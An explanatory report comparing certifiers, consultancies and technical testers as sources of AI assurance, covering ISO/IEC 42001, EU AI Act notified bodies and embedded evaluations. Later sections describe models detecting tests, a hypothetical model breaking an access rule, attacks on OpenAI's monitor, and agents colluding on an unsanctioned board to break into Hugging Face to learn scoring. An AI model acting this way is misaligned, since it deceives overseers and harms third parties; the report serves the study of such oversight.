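ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The final draft, dated January 2025, bars a certifier from consulting for its 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars the certifier from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

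Suppose SmartLoan, the imaginary lender in the KPMG journal's example, wants a certificate. Its certifier may teach a public course on AI management that SmartLoan's staff attend, as long as the material is generic. The certifier may also visit before the audit to settle its scope and check whether SmartLoan is ready, but it may not use that visit to justify a shorter audit. During the audit, it may point out that the fairness reports keep arriving late but may not recommend a particular system for producing them on time.

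Under the general standard, if a firm related to the certifier has advised SmartLoan on its management system, the certifier would also normally wait two years before certifying that system. Auditors are not allowed to make the final decision on the certificate, so an auditor who has grown friendly with the client still has to convince a colleague.

Unlike much of Part 4B of the accountants' code, the rules on what advice certifiers can give are flat prohibitions, and an accreditation authority can check compliance with them. But they cover only certain kinds of advice. A certifier can sell the same client several other certificates, and the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

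### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs some part of its work. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. It then monitors the results, audits itself, reports to senior management and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality and system testing, and the company must state which it uses and explain why it has left out any others.

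The standard is meant to suit a hospital that buys one AI tool as well as a developer that builds hundreds, so it lets each company set most of its own targets. It requires SmartLoan to decide how it will test a scoring model and to keep evidence that it ran those tests. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap in results between men and women.

### How certifiers carry out the audit

ISO/IEC's draft requires a certifier's auditors to know AI methods and terminology, the relevant law, the standard itself, and the client's industry and products. Those who review the audit report need knowledge in the same areas, though the certifier may set a different depth for them. The team must also cover the client's "technical area", which could be a type of AI such as image recognition, an application such as fraud detection, or both. The certifier can assemble a group that has the required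 skills between them, so no one person needs to know everything.

These rules are more specific about AI than anything in the accountants' general assurance standards. But the certifier decides how much knowledge to require in each area, and the accreditation authority has to judge whether that is enough. That judgement is difficult in what BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls "a new certification market", where few auditors can have long experience of AI.

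A binding annex governs audit time, which limits how far a certifier can shorten an audit to win business. The calculation starts with the number of people under the company's control who take part in the AI life cycle, from design to retirement. The certifier then adjusts the number of auditor days for other factors, and separate rules cover companies with several sites. A team of 20 can build a system that makes decisions about millions of people, so headcount is an awkward basis for AI audits and the adjustments have to compensate for it.

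Under the general rules for management systems, the first audit has two stages. Auditors review the company's documents and readiness, then interview staff and sample records to see how the system works in practice. If they find a major failure, such as a risk assessment that nobody carried out, the company must correct it before it can receive the certificate.

The certificate normally lasts three years. During that time the certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year, usually much shorter than the first audit. It does a fuller audit before renewal. It can also make a special visit after a serious complaint or a major change, and suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The bank learns less from a certificate than it would from a SOC 2 type 2 report, but certification commits the auditors to coming back.

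Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading, but a reliable worldwide total of accredited bodies or certificates is hard to establish. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first body to hold accreditation from the American, British and Dutch authorities together, so adding up such accreditations would count it three times. DQS (2026), a German certifier, announced American accreditation in February, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reported Italian accreditation in July. In September, Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026) put the number of bodies accredited by the joint Australian and New Zealand authority at four.

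### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some certifiers, called notified bodies, a legal role. National authorities designate these organisations to check products against EU law before they go on sale. The Act requires such a check, called a conformity assessment, for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but in many cases it lets the developer do the check itself.

| Type of high-risk system | Who does the assessment | Rules apply from |
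|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer fully applies official European standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself; special rules cover police, immigration and asylum authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
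| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products, if product law calls for an outside check | Usually a notified body, but some product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer applies official standards that also cover the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Whoever the law for that sector specifies | 2 August 2028 for the machinery requirements; no common date for the rest |

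This summer's amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set these dates. Most high-risk rules had been due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

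SmartLoan's credit scoring is in the second row, so the Act will not require it to hire a notified body. Developers of general-purpose models, including the frontier companies in the White House accord, have separate obligations under the Act and do not need a notified body to release a model. Jacobs and colleagues also criticise how the Act treats products. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if existing product law requires an outside check, and much of that law did not account for the risks AI might add. Some custom-made medical devices do not need the check, even though similar mass-produced ones do.

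Where a notified body does follow the AI Act's own procedure, its assessment goes well beyond a 42001 audit, and a 42001 certificate would not be an adequate substitute. The body assesses the developer's quality management system (QMS) and technical documentation. It can access the training and testing data, demand further tests, and run its own if the developer's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. The association of European accreditation authorities recommends the product certification standard, 17065, for bodies doing this work because the procedure involves "more than just a QMS audit".

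Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for becoming a notified body. The body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design, market or use high-risk AI systems, and it may not do consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It needs liability insurance and permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data. It may use outside experts, but must have enough competence of its own to evaluate their work, as an accountancy firm would need to if it relied on a specialist for a bioweapons test.

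Designation is also specific to the technology. The amended Act has separate codes for systems that process text, images, audio or structured data, for those that learn from their environment, and for generative AI. A body that has shown competence in medical images cannot assess a generative system without the matching designation.

European Commission's *Article 35* (2026) requires the Commission to keep an up-to-date public list of designated bodies, which shows how many there are so far. Designation appears to have started slowly. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that handle applications.

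The amendments temporarily let existing notified bodies for products assess AI too, if their current approval already covers the Act's main independence and competence rules. These bodies must apply for their own AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the European Union's explanation of the change, the arrangement lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules start. If national authorities remain slow, manufacturers could find few bodies able to assess them when they need one.

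The amendments also change who appoints the notified body in a small group of cases. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the company applies to the European Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. This will mostly concern biometric systems. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the body acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the assignment if the work is poor.

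### A valid certificate and a poor product

The main objection to certifying management systems is that a company can have a good management system and still sell a bad product. Suppose SmartLoan holds an accredited 42001 certificate that covers all its AI. One of its tools confirms applicants' identities by comparing a selfie with a passport photo. SmartLoan's policy allows the tool to reject no more than 2% of genuine applicants, and the monthly reports show 1.8%. But the tool rejects 1% of light-skinned applicants and 9% of dark-skinned ones, who make up a tenth of applicants. Nobody has noticed, because the reports give only the overall rate.

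A certification auditor might not examine this tool, since audits work by sampling. An auditor who did would find a risk assessment, a signed test report, and monthly monitoring results within the company's limit. The certificate would remain valid, as it should if SmartLoan has met the standard. The AI Act would not require a notified body to assess the tool either, because its high-risk biometric category excludes tools that only confirm a claimed identity.

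Certifiers can correctly reply that a management system certificate does not assess a product. The insurance rules reflect this distinction. ISO/IEC's draft requires certifiers to have cover for losses that result from a client's failure to follow 42001, but states that "This is not product liability". The distinction is less help to an applicant who sees "certified AI" on SmartLoan's website, or to a bank whose purchasing department only checks whether a certificate exists.

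They can also argue that a good management system makes such faults less likely and shorter-lived. The standard requires SmartLoan to consider how its tools affect different groups of people, so an auditor who knew about face recognition should ask for error rates by skin colour. If rejected applicants complained, SmartLoan would have to investigate and correct the cause, and the auditors could check this at their next visit. This is the best argument for the certificate, but it depends on a knowledgeable auditor, and up to a year can pass between visits, during which SmartLoan might replace the tool twice.

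Companies can also hide problems from auditors when they know a visit is coming. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system for years, but the company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices. Certifiers generally arrange 42001 audits with the client in advance, which is enough to find careless companies but may miss dishonest ones.

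Certifying the product as well is the more complete answer. ISO/IEC notes that a 42001 certificate can form part of a product certification scheme under 17065, so the second audit need not repeat the first. Certifiers have begun to move in this direction. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI's new schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents behind the AICPA's new joint offering, also includes technical tests.

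A product scheme could catch SmartLoan's fault if it set a maximum error rate for each group and had a competent laboratory test the tool against those limits. Face matching suits this approach because every pair of photos has a right answer. A general chatbot is much harder to certify, since its users ask for almost anything and experts disagree about which failures matter most. The certifier would also have to say which version it had tested and decide how large an update would invalidate the certificate.

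## The case for consultancies

Unlike a certification auditor, a consultancy is allowed to help SmartLoan fix its late fairness reports. It can recommend a system for producing them on time, install it and train staff to use it. For a company that mainly wants to make its AI safer, this help can be more useful than a certificate or a formal opinion.

Consultants also often know the client better than an auditor does. Those who connected SmartLoan's data feeds last year know which feed breaks most often and what the scoring system does when it fails. An auditor working through a list of controls might learn this only if someone mentioned it. Staff may also be franker with an adviser whose findings will stay inside the company, though some companies fear even internal findings. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the consultancy ORCAA, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*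 (2021) that she most often lost work because lawyers worried about discovering a problem the company couldn't fix, and so losing "plausible deniability". A firm that can also repair what it finds gives those lawyers less reason to refuse.

Large consultancies can quickly bring together people with very different skills. Deloitte's Australian firm spent about six months, ending in June 2025, reviewing a largely automated government system that suspends jobseekers' welfare payments. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the team examined social security law, the department's policies and the system's technical design, interviewed staff and compared the programme with others in Australia and abroad. Few certifiers or testing laboratories could do all of this work with their own employees.

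Consultancies can also start work before anyone has agreed on criteria, whereas an accountant needs agreed criteria to give an opinion. A consultant can ask the people affected by a hiring tool what worries them and help the company set a target that an accountant could check later.

### What clients buy

In CPABC's *The trust problem with AI*, Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada describes accountancy firms' AI services as ranging from consulting to independent assessments. Specialist consultancies sell many of the same services. Outsiders can learn something from the resulting reports, but usually less than they might expect from the titles.

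| Work | What the consultancy does | What an outsider may infer | What an outsider may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Lists ways the system could fail and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is | The company knows about the listed risks | That the list is complete, or that the company has acted on it |
| Readiness review | Compares policies and records with a standard before a formal audit | The company has a list of gaps to close | That it has closed them or would pass the audit |
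| Bias review | Compares results for different groups, interviews people affected, or both | How the groups fared, or what people feared, in the use examined | That the system is fair to other groups or in other uses |
| Model validation | Checks a model's data, assumptions and accuracy for a stated purpose | The model performed as reported on the data tested | That it will perform as well on new data or after an update |

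Validation is usually the most technical of these jobs. A consultancy might compare the default rate SmartLoan's model predicted for loans made in 2024 with the actual rate. If the model predicted 4% and the actual rate was 4.1%, a bank could infer that the predictions were accurate for those loans overall. The bank would learn much less about the applicants SmartLoan rejected, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid a loan.

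The numbers in a bias review can also mislead. Under the four-fifths rule, a practical test in American hiring law, a group may have suffered an adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report on the hiring software company HireVue, gives the example of an assessment that 75% of men and 70% of women pass. The ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, which meets the rule. If only 55% of women passed, the ratio would fall to 0.73. But a ratio of 0.93 doesn't show that the assessment picks good employees, or that it is fair to disabled candidates, for whom the employer may have no data. The ratio is also less reliable when the sample is small, so HireVue wanted at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall before it relied on a good result.

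### Why most of this is advice

The client decides what a consultancy looks at and normally owns the result. SmartLoan could ask for a bias review by sex but not by age, and then keep a bad report private or publish only its best page. Companies that buy assurance also negotiate the scope and pay the bill, but an accountant, unlike an adviser, has to consider whether the scope and criteria would mislead the bank and describe both in the report.

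The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, classes paid reviews by contractors, including consultancies such as PwC and Deloitte, as "second-party" audits. The label is a useful warning, but it doesn't separate advice from assurance, because companies pay for both. It is more useful to check whether the report names an assurance standard, gives a conclusion under it and allows outsiders to rely on that conclusion.

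Anyone can call a bias review an audit without holding a licence. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup in 2021 that plenty of people were willing to do so "with no standards", and that she had turned down clients who demanded to review her audits before publication. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), based on a survey of 152 people in the field and ten interviews, recommended requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor from the compliance firm A-LIGN makes the same complaint about the White House accord, and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules would benefit A-LIGN's customers as well as A-LIGN itself.

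A consultancy can choose to meet the conditions for using ISAE 3000, which would make its report an assurance report. Most don't need to, because their clients are buying help rather than assurance.

### HireVue's outside audit

HireVue's software scored candidates partly from recorded video interviews, and critics said its algorithms were biased. On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) published the results of ORCAA's audit and accurately quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. It warned in its report that this use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, but HireVue called it "a representative use case" in its press release.

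*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) describes ORCAA as a consulting company, though ORCAA also sells the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools. In the HireVue audit, it worked like a consultancy. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then helped HireVue rank their concerns and plan its response. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not look at the algorithms' code or training data, although Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes were finished.

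The audit seems to have been useful as advice. HireVue's system set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech or were inaudible. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which evened out the rate but didn't necessarily improve the candidates' scores.

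Other auditors objected to the publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, accused HireVue of turning thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral". HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified the scenario. According to VentureBeat, readers had to accept a legal agreement before reading the report.

The episode shows how easily a client can leave out the limits of a consultancy's work when it announces the result. It is not evidence that HireVue's assessments were biased. ORCAA stated the limits plainly, but it made them easier to leave out by writing a sentence that, on its own, sounds like a verdict on everything HireVue sold. HireVue also announced that the two companies would keep collaborating to improve its products, which gave ORCAA a commercial reason to stay on good terms. HireVue hired a different firm,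 DCI Consulting Group, for a later bias audit.

### A "Statement of Assurance" that was advice

Deloitte titled its summary of the Australian welfare review "Statement of Assurance". On the second page, Deloitte states that its services were "advisory in nature", that it did not follow Australia's assurance standards and that it gives no opinion or conclusion under them. It also tells everyone except the Australian Government not to rely on the document. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte calls the job an "independent assurance review" but says the government ordered it under an agreement for management advisory services.

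In letters released under freedom-of-information law, the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), wrote that it had wanted "independent advice" on whether the system was "operating as intended". The White House accord raises a very similar question about developers' controls and also uses the phrase "operating as intended". A developer could answer that question with a similar document that has a famous firm's name and the word "assurance" on its cover but contains only advice.

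On 22 August 2025, a journalist told the department that the final report of Deloitte's review, dated 4 July, cited two works that their supposed author said did not exist, and an article that also appeared to be invented. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, had alerted the media, and that the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to complete citations and shorten a summary of a court case. Its own checks had caught some of the resulting errors but missed others. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the citation errors.

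The department asked Deloitte to return its final payment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded the money, a little over a fifth of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". The corrected version also needed more work and, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced it on 3 February 2026.

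Deloitte's quality control failed, which shows that even a big firm may not have checked everything in an advisory report. A formal assurance engagement would have required more documentation and perhaps a separate reviewer, though these might have missed the errors too. An outsider found the errors because the department had published the report. Most consultancy reports stay private, so outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

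The episode is weaker evidence on other points. Deloitte says the corrections did not affect its findings. The welfare system ran mainly on programmed rules, so the errors don't show whether Deloitte can examine an AI model. Deloitte also didn't simply tell its client what it wanted to hear, since it reported that it could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully. ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement from an Australian campaign group, highlighted that finding. It stayed in the report after the client had a chance to request changes. In a planning email, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) gave itself until 2 July to send "feedback and/or edits", two days before the date on the final report. Auditors also let clients check drafts for factual mistakes, and it isn't clear what changes the department requested,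 if any.

### When the consultancy has built or sold what it reviews

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to clear precedents for companies compromising their auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. A consultancy may have a further conflict of interest if it helped build or sell the system.

The clearest example is a firm that tests controls it designed. Suppose a consultancy wrote a developer's rule on internet access for models under test, but overlooked the server from which the models download software. The developer then asks it to test the rule for a bank. If the same consultants plan the tests from their original list of connections, every test will pass and the gap will remain. Self-interest worsens this self-review threat, because a bad result would mean admitting that the firm had sold a faulty design. The developer might still learn something from such a test, but the bank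 should not treat it as independent.

The conflict is less obvious, but still present, when different people at the same firm do the two jobs. Suppose a big accountancy firm's advisory arm installs a system that warns SmartLoan about gaps in its approval rates, and the firm's assurance arm then reviews that system for a bank. The reviewers did not choose the warning thresholds and may notice a bad one. But an adverse conclusion would embarrass their colleagues, might expose the firm to a claim and could end a support contract.

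*PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients* (2025) describes PwC's British assurance service as distinct from its advice on AI risks and its testing of AI tools, but gives no detail on what happens when a client wants assurance as well as these other services. Whether the firm should accept the assurance work depends on what its advisers did. A separate team could probably review the finished controls fairly if the advisers commented on a draft policy, but the firm should decline if they set the thresholds on which the assurance conclusion depends.

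An alliance with a developer can threaten a firm's independence even if the firm built nothing. A firm might use a developer's models throughout its business, sell services based on them and then agree to examine the developer's safeguards. A damaging finding could hurt the firm's own sales and prompt awkward questions from every client to whom it had recommended the models, so the firm would also be partly reviewing its own advice.

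### The alliances

Several of the firms that want to provide AI assurance already have alliances with AI developers. Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025) announced that the two companies would also develop products for particular industries and set up a centre of trained Claude specialists at Deloitte. Technology Magazine's *Anthropic's Deloitte Deal Signals a New Era of Enterprise IT* reports that both companies are making a significant investment, but they did not disclose the amounts.

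PwC has expanded its alliance with Anthropic and promotes the results to clients, reporting delivery improvements of up to 70%. Advocate Health, an American health system with a workforce of 167,000, is preparing for full-scale use. KPMG formed a strategic alliance with OpenAI in July 2026. *KPMG working with OpenAI on new enterprise tech model* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the two are developing business software in which people work mainly through AI.

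At least three of the Big Four therefore have a commercial alliance with a developer that signed the White House accord and so needs an external auditor or evaluator. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) had already warned that all four firms' partnerships with AI providers might raise doubts about their independence. The firms could avoid the direct conflict by examining other developers, but KPMG, for example, would then be judging a competitor of its ally OpenAI if it examined Anthropic.

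Accenture, a consultancy outside the Big Four, is the clearest current test of the case for consultancies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work inside Anthropic that includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. This is the usual argument for using a consultancy, and it is a good one, but the deployment business also gives Accenture a commercial interest to protect if it finds something alarming.

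The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do a great deal of business connected with Anthropic without depending on it. But if it sold many services based on Claude, it would find it much harder to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

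### Separate teams, disclosure and waiting periods

Separating reviewers from advisers helps most with blind spots. Reviewers who did not write the internet-access rule can draw up their own list of connections without any pride in the original. The firm can also keep them from seeing the advisers' files and base their pay on the quality of their reviews. But if the partners who lead the reviews share in the whole firm's profits, they still earn less when the advisory arm loses a contract over an unfavourable finding.

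Specific disclosure lets the bank decide how much to trust the result. "We provide other services to the developer" is almost useless. The bank would learn far more from being told that the firm earned $2 million from the review and $40 million from selling services built on the developer's models. Even then, the bank could not work out what a firm without that business would have found. It could hire another firm to check, which SmartLoan's loan applicants cannot do.

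Waiting periods suit projects that have ended. After two years, the normal wait for certifiers, the consultants may have moved on and the client may have replaced much of their design. A wait before the review does not stop the firm from hoping to win advisory work afterwards, so the firm would also have to stay out of that work for a time after the review. With an alliance, the waiting period cannot begin until the alliance ends. Until then, the firm can still advise the developer privately, but someone else should give the bank its conclusion.

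## The case for technical testers

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a developer's new model would try to reach the internet without permission. An accountancy firm could confirm that staff approved every connection, and a certification body could confirm that the developer has a process for considering the risk. Neither would learn what the model does when nobody has approved a connection and its task would be much easier with one. Finding out requires putting the model in that position many times and studying what happens, as technical testers do.

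Supporters of technical testing argue that the most important claims about advanced AI are about how a model behaves, such as whether it could help an amateur make a nerve agent or would hide a mistake from its supervisor. Records of meetings and approvals are only indirect evidence of that behaviour.

A model's abilities are hard to measure because it can fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a tester gives a model 50 hacking problems with a one-line instruction, and it solves five. The tester then provides the software a human hacker would use, a place to keep notes and ten times as long, and the model solves 30. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's abilities in this way. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have badly misled the client. A test result therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, because a more skilled tester might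 get it to solve more problems.

Establishing what a model tends to do is harder still, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Testers therefore have to build realistic situations and check the model's reasoning for signs that it has detected the test.

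This expertise also helps when the evidence is a document. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that this argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. An accountant could verify that the survey took place and that the answers were added up correctly, but judging whether the opinions of 16 staff can support such a conclusion takes knowledge of AI research.

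Testers can examine controls too. In a post from October 2026, METR describes how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR reported in March, also revealed several. An accountant who sampled the alarms from these systems and confirmed that staff reviewed each one would not have found the vulnerabilities, because misbehaviour that gets past a monitor raises no alarm.

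### How an outside evaluation runs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. There is no standard procedure, but most evaluations follow similar steps.

The developer and the tester first agree on the question, the version of the model, the deadline and what the tester may publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the developer's safety claims, which the tester then tries to verify or disprove. For example, a claim that a new model does not try to get round a block on internet access is a better starting point than a request to "assess alignment", because both sides know beforehand what result would count against the claim.

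The developer then provides access. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of the usual safeguards. Testers want a version like this because they can't tell whether a model could do a task if it refuses to try. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI supplied a guide to running the model with its coding software, along with updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

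Much of this information is secret. METR (2026) sorts what it holds into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. A tester that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

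To test the claim about internet access, the tester might write 100 programming tasks that would be easier with a web search. It would block the model's connection except for one route that the instructions forbid, then run each task ten times, because a model can behave differently on each attempt.

Suppose the model uses the forbidden route in 30 of the 1,000 runs. Someone has to read the records to find out why. In 12 of those runs, the model's notes show that it misread an ambiguous instruction and thought the route was allowed. In the other 18, it noted that the route was off limits and used it anyway. The developer might prefer to report only the 18 (1.8%), and a critic all 30 (3%). If the model noted in many of the runs where it avoided the route that the task looked like a test, the rate in ordinary use could be higher than either figure.

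METR faced a similar difficulty when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR warned that the result depended heavily on choices it had made in the analysis.

The developer then reviews a draft. It can reasonably correct mistakes about its own systems and ask for secrets to be removed, but some developers have had more power than that. METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, as METR states at the top. An accountant's opinion would be hard to call independent if the client's communications team had to approve it.

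METR had better terms in February and March, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which carries METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

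Finally, technical testers publish their reviews, and may soon have to publish updated versions. METR (2026) reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It later issued a second version of its review, with an appendix on how it differed from the first.

In accountants' terms, the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was direct work, while this review was closer to attestation because METR was checking Anthropic's own assessment. For an earlier review of this type, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each place where this private evidence affected its conclusions.

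### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

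Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in from its own records. A check of controls might have shown that the isolation had failed. But nobody could have worked out the motive without studying what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned.

The agents' motive affects what OpenAI should do next. If they had only wanted the answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough. But agents that want to know how they will be scored have a reason to misbehave in any test, and perhaps in ordinary graded work. An auditor who saw only the failed isolation might have recommended a stronger barrier, which would not have removed that reason.

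METR was right to say "seemed", because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal why it acted. METR also investigated after the damage was done, and could do so only because OpenAI cooperated. The investigation shows that outsiders with good access can explain an incident, which is easier than predicting one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the incident arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. It adds that some of the worst risks come from models that developers use internally before release, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound because a tester that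 first sees a model in its final week can't report on what it did in the preceding months.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

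| Arrangement | What the testers examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Six people have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, with company equipment and workspace | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
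| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them | Six people work inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access covering training, evaluations and internal use | Apollo Research publishes reports and may explain the conditions and limits of its work; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
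| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Staff work on site for six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety documents | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions and a delay |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The same redaction and delay terms apply to all four assessors.

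Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings.

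Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but said the programme falls short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

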